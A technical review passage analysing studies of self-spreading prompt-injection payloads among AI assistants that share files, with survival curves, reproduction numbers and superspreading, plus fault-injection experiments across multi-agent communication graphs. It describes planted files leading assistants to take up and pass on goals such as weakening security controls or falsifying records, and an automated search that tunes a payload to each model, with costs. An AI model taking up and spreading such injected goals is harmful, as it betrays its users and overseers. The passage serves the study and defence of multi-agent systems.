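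A limit on the number of hops can hide how far an infection would spread. In *CARI* (2026), a study of coding agents, all three models carried a payload through all five hops that the experiment allowed. *CARI* presents this as evidence of feasibility, not as an estimate of the long-run probability per hop. An infection with an 80% chance of continuing at each hop would still get from hop 1 to hop 5 in 41% of chains. *AgentWorm* (2026) also limited chains to five hops, and their mean lengths were 4.1 and 4.8 for two routes of infection. The 4.8 mean is so close to the limit that it gives little indication of how far those chains could have gone.

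*Share-Borne AI Virus* counts a run as censored if every assistant has caught the infection or if the run ends within three time steps of reaching its deepest hop. The researchers chose three because 90% of the observed delays between consecutive hops were no longer than that. In all other runs, they assume that the infection stopped by itself.

They correct for censoring with the Kaplan-Meier estimator, a standard method from medical statistics:

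$$\hat S(h) = \hat S(1)\times\frac{n_1-d_1}{n_1}\times\frac{n_2-d_2}{n_2}\times\cdots\times\frac{n_{h-1}-d_{h-1}}{n_{h-1}}$$

Here $n_j$ is the number of runs that reached hop $j$, and $d_j$ is the number that stopped there for good. The estimator calculates the share of runs at each hop that didn't stop there, then multiplies these shares.

The researchers also summarise the whole curve in one number, the continuation probability. This is the chance that an infection which has reached one hop reaches the next, on the assumption that this chance is the same at every hop. If $D$ is the number of runs that stopped for good after infecting at least one assistant, the estimate is

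$$\hat c = \frac{\sum (H-1)}{\sum (H-1) + D}$$

where the sums cover all runs that reached hop 1. The numerator counts successful continuations, and the denominator adds the failures.

### Five runs worked through

Take five runs whose deepest hops are 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4.

| Run | Deepest hop | How it ended | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | Stopped | 0 |
| B | 2 | Stopped | 1 |
| C | 3 | Stopped | 2 |
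| D | 3 | Censored | 2 |
| E | 4 | Censored | 3 |

Only run E reached hop 4, so the observed $S(4)$ is 1/5, or 0.2. For the corrected figure, start with the five runs that reached hop 1. One stopped there, which leaves 4/5. Four reached hop 2 and one stopped, which gives 3/4. Three reached hop 3, and one of them, run C, stopped for good:

$$\hat S(4) = \frac{4}{5}\times\frac{3}{4}\times\frac{2}{3} = 0.4$$

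The correction doubles the estimate. The five runs contain eight continuations and three stops, so the continuation probability is 8/11, or about 0.73. Solving $0.73^x = 0.5$ shows that half of the surviving infections die out in about 2.2 hops.

The two formulas treat run D differently. The simulation ended before D could succeed or fail at the next hop, and the continuation probability leaves out that attempt. The Kaplan-Meier formula includes D among the three runs at hop 3 but not among the stops, so in effect it counts D as having continued. Without D, the last factor would be 1/2 and the corrected $S(4)$ would be 0.3. With only five runs, this choice matters about as much as the correction itself.

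The correction also assumes that censored runs would have fared like the others. *Pitfalls and perils of survival analysis under incorrect assumptions* explains that patients who leave a study should have the same future risk as comparable patients who stay. That may not hold here, because an infection that has reached every assistant counts as censored and is likely to be one of the most contagious.

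Counting in hops instead of time creates a problem that health economists also face when they analyze costs. *A Tutorial on Net Benefit Regression for Real-World Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* explains that healthier patients run up costs more slowly, so those with low costs when a study ends aren't a random selection, and the standard methods aren't valid on a scale of costs. Infections likewise accumulate hops at different speeds. If slow infections are also more fragile, censoring removes them at low hop counts and makes the corrected curve too high at later hops. The removal of highly contagious infections from small workflows would bias the curve downward. Nobody knows which effect is larger, but both grow with the amount of censoring.

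### Results in the small workflows

The researchers obtained these results for the 36 workflows, with hop survival before correction:

| Model | Hold the goal | Can pass it on | S(1) | S(2) | S(3) | S(4) | Continuation probability (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 32% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.71 (0.63–0.77) |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 37% | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.84 (0.78–0.90) |
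| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 73% | 0.99 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.61 | 0.93 (0.90–0.97) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 71% | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.98 (0.97–1.00) |

With every model, the planted file infected at least one assistant in most runs. After that, half of the surviving infections die out every two hops with GPT-5.6 Luna and every four hops with Kimi-K2.6.

For all four models, the steepest proportional fall in infections is between hops 3 and 4. With GPT-OSS-120B, for example, 96% of infections that reach hop 2 also reach hop 3, but only 69% of those that reach hop 3 also reach hop 4. Four different models are unlikely to all become more resistant at the same hop, but they share the same workflows, and a workflow with three assistants can't have a fourth hop. The censoring correction should remove this kind of drop.

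The correction for censoring matters a lot for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because 65 of the 69 runs were censored. The estimate therefore rests on only four observed stops and roughly 200 continuations. In the corrected curve, 85% of infections are still alive at hop 7. At the estimated continuation probability of 0.98, it would take 34 hops to lose half of them, but the workflows had at most 12 assistants. It's safer to conclude that the experiment was too small to find where infections on this model stop.

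The share infected also varies widely around these averages. For GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6, it ranged from none to all in a single workflow, even among workflows with similar workloads, so the researchers calculate their margins of error by resampling whole workflows.

The spread of an infection also depends on its goal. When the researchers repeated the experiment with only security-critical goals, such as weakening a security control or falsifying a record, $S(4)$ fell to between 0.08 and 0.39. However, their table shows that the share of assistants able to pass the infection on rose from 73% to 80% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 71% to 89% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which contradicts their statement that every measure was equal or lower for every model. In the main runs, 98% of DeepSeek-V4-Pro assistants held the goal but only 71% could spread it. That gap is probably not a fixed trait of the model,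 given the rise to 89% with security-critical goals and the near disappearance of the gap in the larger workflows.

A separate test without the outside service gives some idea of how much the service contributed. It used a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, on 30 workflows and counted only full infections. Survival was 0.38 at hop 1, 0.30 at hop 2, 0.12 at hop 3 and 0.05 at hop 4. Because the model and the definition of infection both changed, the service may not account for the whole difference.

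The continuation probability in that test was 0.73, about the same as GPT-5.6 Luna's in the main runs, although the planted file infected somebody only half as often. The continuation probability starts from hop 1 and ignores how hard it was to get there. It also averages over an uneven decline. After correction, about 92% of the infections at hop 1 reached hop 2, but only about half of those at hop 2 reached hop 3. Assistants that held the payload left it out of 32% of the files they wrote at the first hop and of about 65% at the next two. (The counts at those later hops are very small.)

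Hop survival also requires a yes-or-no judgment at each hop, which works better for a payload than for an opinion. *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026) measures how far planted comments about a political recall shift the stance of successive agents. In one direction, the shift fell from 0.066 to 0.058 to 0.047 over three hops. In the other, it was still 0.078 at the third hop. Agents were moving back towards the view they would have taken from the evidence alone, but three hops were too few to show whether they would reach it. A survival curve for the same data would depend almost entirely on the smallest shift the experimenter chose to count as survival.

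### Encounter, conversion and transmission

*Share-Borne AI Virus* splits a clean assistant's risk of infection into encounter, the probability that a file it reads carries the payload, and conversion, the probability that it then takes up the goal. Conversion was 1.00 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 0.94 for GPT-OSS-120B, 0.76 for Kimi-K2.6 and 0.69 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Encounter was lower, between 0.18 and 0.55.

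The researchers conclude that exposure limits the spread more than resistance does. The arithmetic is right, but exposure depends partly on how the models behave. All four models worked through the same schedule of reading and writing, so their behaviour must account for most of the threefold difference in exposure between some of them. Assistants on GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro reproduced the goal in 83% to 86% of the files they wrote after infection. Those on the other two models did so about half as often, which exposed other assistants to fewer infected files.

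These figures allow a rough estimate of the transmission probability per contact, where a contact means reading a file that an infected assistant wrote. If readers are as likely to open an infected file as a clean one, this probability is the share of files that carry the goal multiplied by conversion. The estimate is roughly 0.3 for GPT-5.6 Luna and Kimi-K2.6 and 0.8 or a little more for the other two. Transmission probability therefore differs by a factor of nearly three across the models, although how readily they take up the payload differs by a factor of only about one and a half.

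GPT-5.6 Luna thus has a transmission probability of about 0.3 and a continuation probability of 0.71. The two don't conflict. An infection continues if at least one contact succeeds, and there may be several. If each of $m$ contacts transmits with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

$$\text{chance of continuing} = 1-(1-p)^m$$

With $p = 0.3$, the continuation probability is 30% for one contact, 66% for three and 88% for six. Several assistants may also be infected at the same hop, and any of them can pass the infection to the next. The continuation probability therefore rises with the number of readers and infected assistants, even if $p$ stays the same. It equals $p$ only in a relay with a single receiver at each hop. *AgentWorm*'s success rates per hop, 0.86 and 0.96, presumably come from such a relay.

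Confusing the transmission probability, $p$, with another measure leads to wrong forecasts. Under Papadopoulos and colleagues' rule, an infection tends to grow when each infected agent meets more than $1/p$ others. If $p$ were 0.3, growth would take four contacts, but someone who used 0.71 instead would conclude that two are enough.

### Thirty assistants and the reproduction number

In the larger workflows, the infection reached 60% to 80% of assistants with GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% to 97% with Kimi-K2.6 and 90% to 100% with the other two models. The deepest chains reached hop 8. These runs started from three planted files instead of one and lasted much longer, so Luna's increase from 38% doesn't show that larger networks are more vulnerable.

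To calculate the reproduction number, $R$, the researchers needed to identify the source of each infection. They attributed it to the last file the assistant had read before its infection that was planted or came from an infected assistant. These links are mostly inferred from timing. The judge had examined the file behind only 24 of them, though in 23 of the 24 the file did carry the infection.

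| Model | $R$, infected by step 15 | $R$, infected in steps 16–30 | Dispersion $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.32 | 0.94 | over 1,000 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 2.12 | 0.41 | 0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.57 | 0.57 | 1.18 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.59 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

$R$ depends heavily on the period over which it is averaged. Over a whole outbreak, $R$ in such a reconstruction is always below 1, because each infected agent has at most one source and the first ones have none among the agents. An early average shows whether the infection could grow while most agents were still clean. Later averages are lower because few clean agents remain and because agents infected near the end have no time to infect others.

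The early figures come from only 19 to 30 infected agents per model. Kimi-K2.6's average of 2.12 includes one assistant that infected 19 others, and the average for the other 24 agents is about 1.4. The ranking of the models by $R$ therefore depends on one widely read assistant.

An average can hide such cases. *Fast Response to Superspreading*, a paper on COVID-19, points out that $R$ is 1 if ten people each infect one other, and also if one of the ten infects ten and the rest infect nobody. The second pattern, superspreading, was common in the larger workflows. Of all infected assistants, 53% infected no one, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of transmissions. The dispersion parameter $k$ in the table measures this unevenness. A value well below 1 means a few agents cause most transmissions, while a very large value means the differences between agents look like chance. With GPT-5.6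 Luna, no assistant infected more than three others.

Some of the 53% had no chance to infect anyone because the run was nearly over. Among assistants infected by step 30, 43% infected no one, so late infection explains only part of the result. Estimates of $k$ are also sensitive to which cases are included. In *An open-access database of infectious disease transmission trees to explore superspreader epidemiology*, leaving out cases with no recorded onward infection made $k$ about ten times larger.

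Uneven spread also makes it harder to predict a single outbreak. *EVOMAL* (2026) applies a standard result about branching processes: an infection can die out by chance even when $R$ is above 1. Suppose each infected agent infects nobody half of the time and three others the other half. Then $R$ is 1.5. If $\eta$ is the probability that the infection eventually dies out, it does so either at once or because all three new branches die out:

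$$\eta = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\eta^3$$

The smallest solution is 0.62, so the infection dies out in 62% of cases, although on average it grows by half in every generation. (With three separate starting infections, all of them would die out only 24% of the time.)

The larger workflows couldn't show this, because the researchers built them so that outbreaks would neither die out nor trivially reach every assistant. They placed 65% to 80% of the assistants within three hops of a planted file's first reader and ensured that at least two independent files could reach each assistant. In the 36 small workflows, too, the schedule gives the infection a path to every assistant. An early $R$ of 1.3 to 2.1 therefore describes how these models behave on a schedule that favours spread. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) argues more generally for estimating $R$ in each deployment rather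 than from a benchmark that tests a single step, because repeated contacts and limited capacity shift the threshold for growth.

A file can also infect agents long after it is written, whatever its earlier readers did. In one DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, a single file written at step 5 directly infected 14 assistants over the next 41 steps. In another, the first reader of a planted file never took up the goal but all three later readers did, so an experiment that counted only the first reader would have recorded a failure.

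One group of infections in a GPT-OSS-120B run did not spread for 23 steps and then infected five more assistants. This casts some doubt on the three-step rule for deciding when an infection has stopped. The rule is based on delays in runs of 10 to 20 steps, which were too short to show a 23-step delay. Some infections counted as stopped may not have been read yet, in which case the continuation probabilities are too low. Varying the window changed the researchers' estimates by at most 0.04, but they only tried windows of two to four steps.

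### Steps, rounds and hours

In the larger file workflows, the number of infected assistants grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town, the number of infected agents grew nearly exponentially at first. The difference in schedules is enough to explain the difference in growth. Every agent in the town had a conversation in every turn, so more infected agents meant more infectious conversations. The file workflows spread about 190 tasks over 60 steps, or roughly three per step, and some of those were writing tasks. Even if nearly every file carried the payload, only a few assistants could become infected in one step.

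The generation interval is the time between an agent's infection and the infections it causes. The median was 9 time steps for GPT-5.6 Luna and 10 for each of the other three models, a small difference given how much their susceptibility varies. The researchers take this as a sign that the interval reflects the schedule.

The longest chain ran on Kimi-K2.6, from an infection at step 5 to the eighth hop at step 44. A step has no fixed length in hours, so those 39 steps would take a day and a half if each is an hour, or about eight weeks if each is a working day. An administrator who checks the assistants' memories once a week would be far too late in the first case but could intervene several times in the second.

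Other studies measure time in different units, such as the rounds of interaction that Xie and colleagues count. In most of the small file workflows, only about a quarter of the people act in any one step, so about four steps produce as much activity as one round in which everyone acts. An infection that spreads equally well per contact would therefore look about four times slower in steps than in rounds.

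*AgentWorm* counts interaction cycles, and its projections use $R_0$ for the number of new infections that each infected agent causes per cycle. $R_0$ usually means the reproduction number, which is the total number of infections an agent causes over its whole infectious life in an otherwise clean population. *AgentWorm*'s basic scenario clears 5% of infections per cycle, so an infection lasts 20 cycles on average, and an agent that causes 0.5 infections per cycle would cause about ten in total. A reader who mistook the 0.5 for a reproduction number would wrongly expect the outbreak to die out.

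Experimenters can make their results easier to compare by also reporting the number of contacts per new infection. That number doesn't depend on elapsed time, and anyone who knows how often agents in a real system read one another's files can convert it into days.

### A payload tuned to each model

The researchers developed a separate payload for each model, using an AI agent that proposed wordings and tested them on 12 other workflows. The search took 109 test runs for GPT-OSS-120B and 4,002 for GPT-5.6 Luna. It could stop once a wording reached the second hop in more than half the runs, both on the workflows used for the search and on a reserved set. Luna's $S(2)$ of 0.57 on the final workflows is only slightly above that threshold, so it may reflect when the search stopped as much as the model itself. A longer search might have produced a higher figure.

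The effort is worth measuring separately. Model calls cost $1.71 for GPT-OSS-120B and $198.58 for GPT-5.6 Luna, a more than hundredfold difference that doesn't show in the infection rates. Both sums are small for an attacker, though neither includes the cost of the searching agent.

Each population in *Share-Borne AI Virus* ran on a single model, which makes it easier for a payload to spread. In a real office, Alice's assistant may run on one model and Bob's on another, so a payload tuned to the first also has to work on the second. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that payloads often transfer poorly between models. A mixed population might therefore stop infections that would spread if every agent ran on the same model, but the paper didn't test one.

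The researchers also searched for a payload against Grok 4.6 but stopped after 571 runs because of the cost. By then, about a fifth of the test runs were reaching the second hop. For Luna, the rate was about a tenth after a similar number of runs, then stayed near zero for another 1,500 before the search succeeded. The researchers expect that the Grok 4.6 search would also have succeeded eventually, but they base this on Luna alone. They didn't test the strongest assistants available.

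## Choosing the communication graph and the injection point

The researchers who studied file-sharing assistants arranged their larger workflows so that at least two independent files could reach every assistant. With fewer shared files, the same payload on the same models would probably have infected fewer assistants. A measure of spread therefore depends on the communication graph and where in it the experimenter plants the fault, as well as on the agents themselves.

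### Five common graphs

*Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists four typical structures for agent networks: layered, centralised, decentralised and a shared message pool. Fault-injection experiments often use simpler shapes, any of which the company report network could take. The table shows how many routes a wrong founding year could take from the researcher to the checker without passing through any agent twice.

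| Graph | Arrangement | Routes | Shortest route | Who can correct the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Planner, researcher, writer, checker in a line | 1 | 2 hops | The writer, then the checker |
| Star | All messages go through the planner | 1 | 2 hops | The planner, then the checker |
| Hierarchy | Planner and researcher report to the writer, who reports to the checker | 1 | 2 hops | The writer, then the checker |
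| Full mesh | Everyone writes to everyone | 5 | 1 hop | Everyone |
| Loop | A chain in which the checker can return work to the researcher | 1 | 2 hops | As in the chain, then the researcher on another try |

In the chain, the checker sees only what the writer kept. If the writer has turned 1987 into "nearly forty years in business", the checker has less detail to check. In the star, the planner can either stop the error or pass it to every other agent. A hierarchy is a star with levels, and its managers can compare answers only if two subordinates have covered the same material. The loop lets the researcher look at the register again, which is consistent with the resilience Jia and colleagues reported for looped workflows. But a checker that has accepted 1987 won't send the draft back.

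All five routes in the full mesh start with the researcher, so they aren't independent checks. If the planner and the writer both repeat 1987, the checker receives the same mistake from three agents and may take it for agreement.

Whether an extra route helps depends on whether the error arises in a message or in an agent. Suppose the researcher has the right year, 1978, and the injector changes it to 1987 in the message to the writer. With a direct link from the researcher, the checker still receives 1978. But if the researcher itself has the wrong year, the same link gives the checker another copy of 1987.

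### Drawing the graph from what each agent reads

An organisation chart does not always show which agents read which outputs. The chart for the company report chain has three arrows, but if the software keeps all messages in a pool that every later agent reads, there are six links, and the checker reads the researcher's notes directly. An experimenter who trusts the chart would blame the writer for passing on a wrong year that the checker had read in the notes.

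Shared memory, a common folder and a conversation history create links of this kind. A link on the chart may also fail to pass on the error, for example if the software shortens the researcher's notes to save space and cuts the sentence with the year.

*ValueFlow* (Liu, Liu and Shen, 2026) treats each call to a model as a separate point in the graph. If the writer drafts, the checker objects and the writer redrafts, the graph contains the writer twice, with the checker in between. This turns the loop into a line whose links all point forward in time, so the experimenter can count the hops from the fault to any later output. An agent's memory file then counts as a link from the agent's earlier call to its later one.

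The safest way to get the communication graph is to log the full input of every model call and note whose text it contains. If the agents choose whom to write to or which files to open, a graph drawn in advance is only a prediction, because those choices can change from run to run.

The experimenter also has to decide which agents' outputs to score. In Yu and colleagues' model of error propagation, the predicted effect of an error depends on the topology, the error's location, and the choice of output. If only the checker's output is scored, an error scores zero when the researcher and the writer adopt it but the checker corrects it.

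### Three workflows and one extra link

Zhou and colleagues compared three graphs in a study of more than 29,000 runs. The 100 tasks came from five domains: online shopping, website administration, a Reddit-style forum, software repair and office work. The models were DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. All three workflows ran in AutoGen, a framework for building agent networks:

- **Sequential:** a planner passes the task to a worker, the worker's evidence goes to a verifier, and the verifier reports to an agent that makes the final decision.
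- **Flat:** the same path, plus a direct link that takes the worker's evidence to the deciding agent.
- **Hierarchical:** a supervisor gives the task to a worker, then checks the evidence and decides by itself.

The researchers numbered the points where a message could go wrong. I1 is the initial task, where they injected no faults because losing the task could prevent the run from starting. I2 is a request for an action, I3 is an observation returned by a tool or website, and I4 is the handoff of evidence to the agent that verifies or decides.

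The main experiment used six faults. One was the loss of a request at I2. The other five affected the evidence handoff at I4, where the message was lost, past its deadline, outdated, altered in meaning or incomplete.

With an injected fault, the Flat workflow completed 53.0% of runs, compared with 3.3% for Sequential and 3.2% for Hierarchical. The ranking was the same for all three models. Clean-conditional loss ranged from 36.8% to 61.6% across models for Flat, and from 96.5% to 97.2% for the other two workflows.

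Flat is Sequential with one more link, which carries a copy of the evidence from before the injector altered it. Five of the six faults hit the handoff that this link bypasses, so the results don't establish that networks should have fewer levels. Sequential and Hierarchical have very different layouts but scored almost the same, presumably because each has a single route for the evidence.

A further comparison included faults at earlier points. It matched runs by task, model, fault and repetition, so that only the workflow differed:

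| Fault | Flat's advantage over the other two workflows |
|---|---|
| Request lost (I2) | Within 0.5 points of zero |
| Observation lost (I3) | Within 0.7 points of zero |
| Observation altered (I3) | Within 0.3 points of zero |
| Evidence lost (I4) | 66.5 to 66.6 points |
| Evidence altered (I4) | 41.3 to 42.3 points |

If these five faults had equal weight, Flat's average advantage would be about 22 points, less than half of the 50 points in the main experiment. With only the first three faults, the advantage would be close to zero. The size of the main result therefore depends on how many faults the researchers placed at I4.

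They also tested the extra link directly, with 18 runs per condition. When they corrupted only the ordinary handoff, Flat succeeded in all 18 runs and Sequential in none. When they corrupted every path that carried the evidence, including the extra link, Flat succeeded in none. This strongly suggests that the benefit came from an uncorrupted copy of the evidence, not from the shape of the network itself.

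The extra link helped more with lost evidence than with altered evidence, probably because after a loss the deciding agent has only the good copy, whereas after an alteration it must choose between two versions. The effect of the fault also varied by task. Under Flat, altered evidence led to failure in 99.6% of shopping runs but only 3.1% of software repairs. Evidence with missing parts led to failure in 53.0% of shopping runs and in all software repairs, where the evaluator required explicit evidence for the final decision.

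### The same lost message at three stages

The administration tasks show how much the injection point matters within one graph. These are the success rates, in percent, when a message got lost in runs whose clean partner had succeeded:

| Workflow | Model | Request lost (I2) | Observation lost (I3) | Evidence lost (I4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 90.7 | 72.2 | 0.0 |
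| Sequential | Qwen3.5-9B | 72.4 | 75.9 | 0.0 |
| Sequential | Qwen3.8-27B | 56.2 | 35.4 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 94.6 | 62.5 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical | Qwen3.5-9B | 75.0 | 75.0 | 0.0 |
| Hierarchical | Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1 | 34.7 | 0.0 |
| Flat | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 87.0 | 75.9 | 94.4 |
| Flat | Qwen3.5-9B | 75.0 | 78.6 | 96.4 |
| Flat | Qwen3.8-27B | 55.1 | 34.7 | 100.0 |

(Each model has its own set of matched runs, so the table doesn't rank the models.)

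The worker in these tasks opens one page after another, so it may see a lost table again on a later page. Zhou and colleagues checked 110 DeepSeek runs under Sequential and Hierarchical in which an observation was lost. In 82 of them the worker received another table afterwards, and 74 of those runs succeeded. The other 28 all failed. The worker has finished browsing by the evidence handoff (I4). None of the 110 matching runs with a fault at that point contained a later tool call, and none succeeded.

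On the forum, software and office tasks, the worker had no such later chance, so losing a request or an observation led to failure in every matched run, whatever the workflow. After a lost evidence handoff, Flat's success rate was 92.7–100% on forum tasks, 78.9–100% on software tasks and 42.9–100% on office tasks. On shopping tasks it was only 53.3% with the best model and 0% with the worst, so an intact second route doesn't guarantee success.

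### Failures that stay silent

About two thirds of all failures had complete detection records. Of these 8,335 failures, 1,722 (20.7%) were silent. Failures were silent in 76.2% of cases involving messages with missing content, compared with 10.0% for outdated messages and 2.3% for lost requests. Messages with missing content produced 69.6% of all silent failures. The overall rate therefore depends on the mix of faults, and would be higher in an experiment with more messages that have missing content.

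It also depends on the graph, in a way that can mislead. In a matched comparison, silent failures made up 51.6% of Flat's failures but only 18.6% of Sequential's. That makes Flat look worse at noticing faults. As a share of all runs, though, the two had nearly the same rate of silent failures:

| Workflow | Silent failures | Other failures | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential | 17.6% of runs | 77.0% of runs | 94.6% of runs |
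| Flat | 16.6% of runs | 15.5% of runs | 32.1% of runs |

The extra link prevented most of the visible failures but hardly any of the silent ones, so silent failures made up a larger share of those that remained.

A second route can also hide adoption from anyone who looks only at the score. In one set of faulty runs on Flat, every task succeeded, yet an agent accepted incorrect evidence in 97.2% of the runs. With an added step that checks the evidence, these acceptances disappeared and the score stayed at 100%.

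### Changing the graph or changing the model

Zhou and colleagues then compared how many failed runs they could rescue by changing the model or the workflow. They used 1,408 combinations of task, fault and repetition for which they knew the outcome with every model and workflow. Switching to another model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of the failures, while switching to the Flat workflow rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. The two changes rescued largely different runs.

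The choice of model still matters once the evidence arrives, as the range of 36.8% to 61.6% in Flat's losses indicates. But no model can use evidence it never receives, and two of the five faults in the comparison remove a message before Flat's extra link could carry anything. The study compared only three models, none of them the strongest available, and a better one might well notice more of the altered messages.

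### Why a hierarchy can come first or last

In an earlier experiment with faulty agents, Huang and colleagues found that a hierarchy lost the least performance, but the hierarchy that Zhou and colleagues tested lost nearly all of it. Both results can be right, because the experiments used different arrangements, both called hierarchies, and injected different faults.

A manager can question a subordinate's wrong claim, but it can't question evidence that was lost before reaching it. The manager's role also matters. In Zhou and colleagues' hierarchy, the supervisor sets the task, checks the evidence and makes the decision, so no separate agent reviews its judgement. It also has only one worker, whereas with two investigating the same question, it could have compared their answers or carried on with one of them. Applying either result to another system would require knowing how many independent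 sources the manager has and whether the fault leaves any of them unaffected.

*Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, a study of attacks on networks of web-based agents, gives another reason for caution. In a post about the work, the researchers write that they had expected architecture to at least have effects in the same direction across environments. Instead, the direction varied, and they can't fully explain why.

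### One attacker in five graphs

An early comparison of graphs shows how easily the effect of a graph's shape can be confused with the effect of the seed agent's position. In *NetSafe*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) made one of six GPT-4o-mini agents an attacker. The attacker defended a wrong answer through ten rounds of discussion, and the researchers measured the accuracy of the other five agents. In one test, the agents judged whether each of 153 factual statements was true.

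The version published in 2025 concludes that more connected networks are more vulnerable. Its results on the factual statements don't quite fit that conclusion:

| Graph | Links | Attacker's position | Average distance to the other agents | Accuracy at the start | Accuracy after ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | 5 | End | 3.0 hops | 93.5% | 84.2% |
| Ring | 6 | Any (all alike) | 1.8 hops | 93.9% | 78.2% |
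| Tree | 5 | Root | 1.6 hops | 93.9% | 75.0% |
| Star | 10 | Centre | 1.0 hop | 95.0% | 66.8% |
| Full mesh | 15 | Any (all alike) | 1.0 hop | 94.1% | 80.4% |

The attacker's positions follow from the paper's figures for its eigenvector centrality, which is high for agents with well-connected neighbours. The chain's 0.232 matches an agent at the end, and the tree's 0.512 matches the root. The centre of a plain six-agent star would score 0.707, but the paper's 0.544 fits a star whose outer agents are also joined in a ring, so the table lists ten links for the star.

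The chain and the tree have the same number of links, but the tree ended nine points lower. The full mesh has the most links and came second. Distance from the attacker accounts for the order of the other four graphs: the closer the attacker was to the rest, the lower their accuracy. (The 2024 version also points out that Agent 6 was about ten points less accurate next to the attacker in the ring than at the far end of the chain.)

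The star and the full mesh have the same average distance, so something else must explain their different results. Besides the attacker's messages, each honest agent receives messages from two other honest agents in the star and four in the full mesh. Hearing from more honest agents may have helped them keep the right answer, although the experiment didn't test this separately.

In *NetSafe*, the attacker's centrality correlated negatively with accuracy, at −0.9 on a scale from −1 to 1, as one would expect if a more central attacker does more damage. *NetSafe* nevertheless treats the negative sign as a reason to play down centrality as a guide to safety. The value of −0.9 means that in every pair of graphs except the ring and the full mesh, which tied on centrality, the network with the more central attacker ended up less accurate. The same was true of the common-sense questions. With only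 five graphs this is thin evidence, but it supports the attacker's position as an explanation at least as well as it supports the number of links.

The pattern did not hold on mathematics problems. The full mesh did best, at 85.8%, and the tree worst, at 83.0%, but the difference is too small to conclude much about either graph. When the attacker promoted stereotypes instead of false facts, the other agents were at least 99.8% accurate at the end in all five graphs. If no other agent adopts the error, it doesn't spread, so comparing graphs can't reveal a difference.

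### Central and peripheral seeds

Keeping one graph and moving the injection point is cleaner. Xie and colleagues did this in two frameworks arranged as stars, injecting the error at either the central manager or an outer worker. In LangGraph, errors injected at the manager always led to system-wide failure. In CrewAI, the infection rate was 6.29 times as high from the manager as from a worker. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the rate from a worker was at most about 16%.

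A worker's error has to win over the manager before it can reach anyone else, much like the idea in Papadopoulos and colleagues' separate graph. But a ratio such as 6.29 is hard to interpret without the two rates behind it. With five workers, one contact per link and a transmission probability of $p$, an error infects an average of $5p$ others if it starts with the manager and $p + 4p^2$ if it starts with a worker:

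| Transmission probability | Infected from the centre | Infected from the edge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.14 | 3.6 |
| 0.9 | 4.5 | 4.14 | 1.1 |

The ratio is larger when the agents resist the error better. A high ratio therefore doesn't mean that the network is in more danger, only that the starting point makes more difference. (Managers may also be more persuasive than workers, which this calculation leaves out.)

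Liu and colleagues ran a related test with values instead of facts. They shifted one agent towards or away from a value, such as concern for its public image, in a chain, a tree, a star, a mesh and two layered networks. The effect on the final outputs grew with the number of output agents that the shifted agent could reach. A fault injected into an agent with no path to the final agent can't affect the result, however easily the agents are influenced.

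### Adding links while the agents stay the same

In *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) removed links at random from a full mesh of six GPT-3.5 agents until only a chain remained. They made one agent at a time give a wrong answer to questions that the network had answered correctly, and recorded how often the final answer changed. This rate was highest in the full mesh and up to 19% lower in the chain.

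Their measure divides each agent's effect by the square root of its number of links. This lowers the scores of dense graphs, so the difference in actual wrong answers was presumably greater than 19%.

In a reverse version of the experiment, one agent received the correct answer to questions the network had got wrong. The correct answer spread better in dense graphs too, with an effect 10.5% higher in the full mesh than in the chain. Overall accuracy was highest in graphs of intermediate density. An experiment that injects only errors will tend to favour sparse graphs, because it doesn't measure the useful information that extra links would carry.

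Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026), in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks*, examined whether added links make agents more likely to believe a false report or only expose more agents to it. They arranged six copies of Grok 4.3 in a ring, in a graph where each agent had four neighbours, and in a full mesh. One agent started with a false answer to a made-up question. Each of the others had its own source with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90, and the false report had a stated reliability of 0.80.

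| Graph | Neighbours per agent | Neighbours that adopted the error | Share of exposed neighbours | Share of all other agents infected in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 0.200 |
| Four neighbours | 4 | 1.33 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Full mesh | 5 | 1.67 | 0.333 | 0.333 |

(The last column comes from 12 of the 36 tasks, which the researchers followed until the spread stopped.)

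The number of neighbours that adopted the error rose with the number exposed, but the share stayed at exactly one third because of the experiment's design. The model followed the more reliable source in all 420 decisions, and only two of the six agents' sources had a reliability below 0.80. Niu and colleagues therefore call the experiment a test of following instructions, not an estimate of how readily agents believe false claims.

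It still shows how a graph can limit the spread of an error without making any agent more careful. In the ring, a susceptible agent avoids the error if the agents between it and the seed resist, whereas in the full mesh the seed reaches every susceptible agent directly. Increasing the number of neighbours from four to five did not increase the final spread, because four were enough to reach every agent that could be infected in these tasks.

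### Rules for a fair comparison

The agents and tasks should stay the same when the graph changes. Flat and Sequential nearly meet this standard because they differ by one link. The comparison with Hierarchical is weaker because the supervisor takes over several roles. Niu and colleagues gave the same agents the same 36 tasks in each graph and varied the order in which they ran the graphs.

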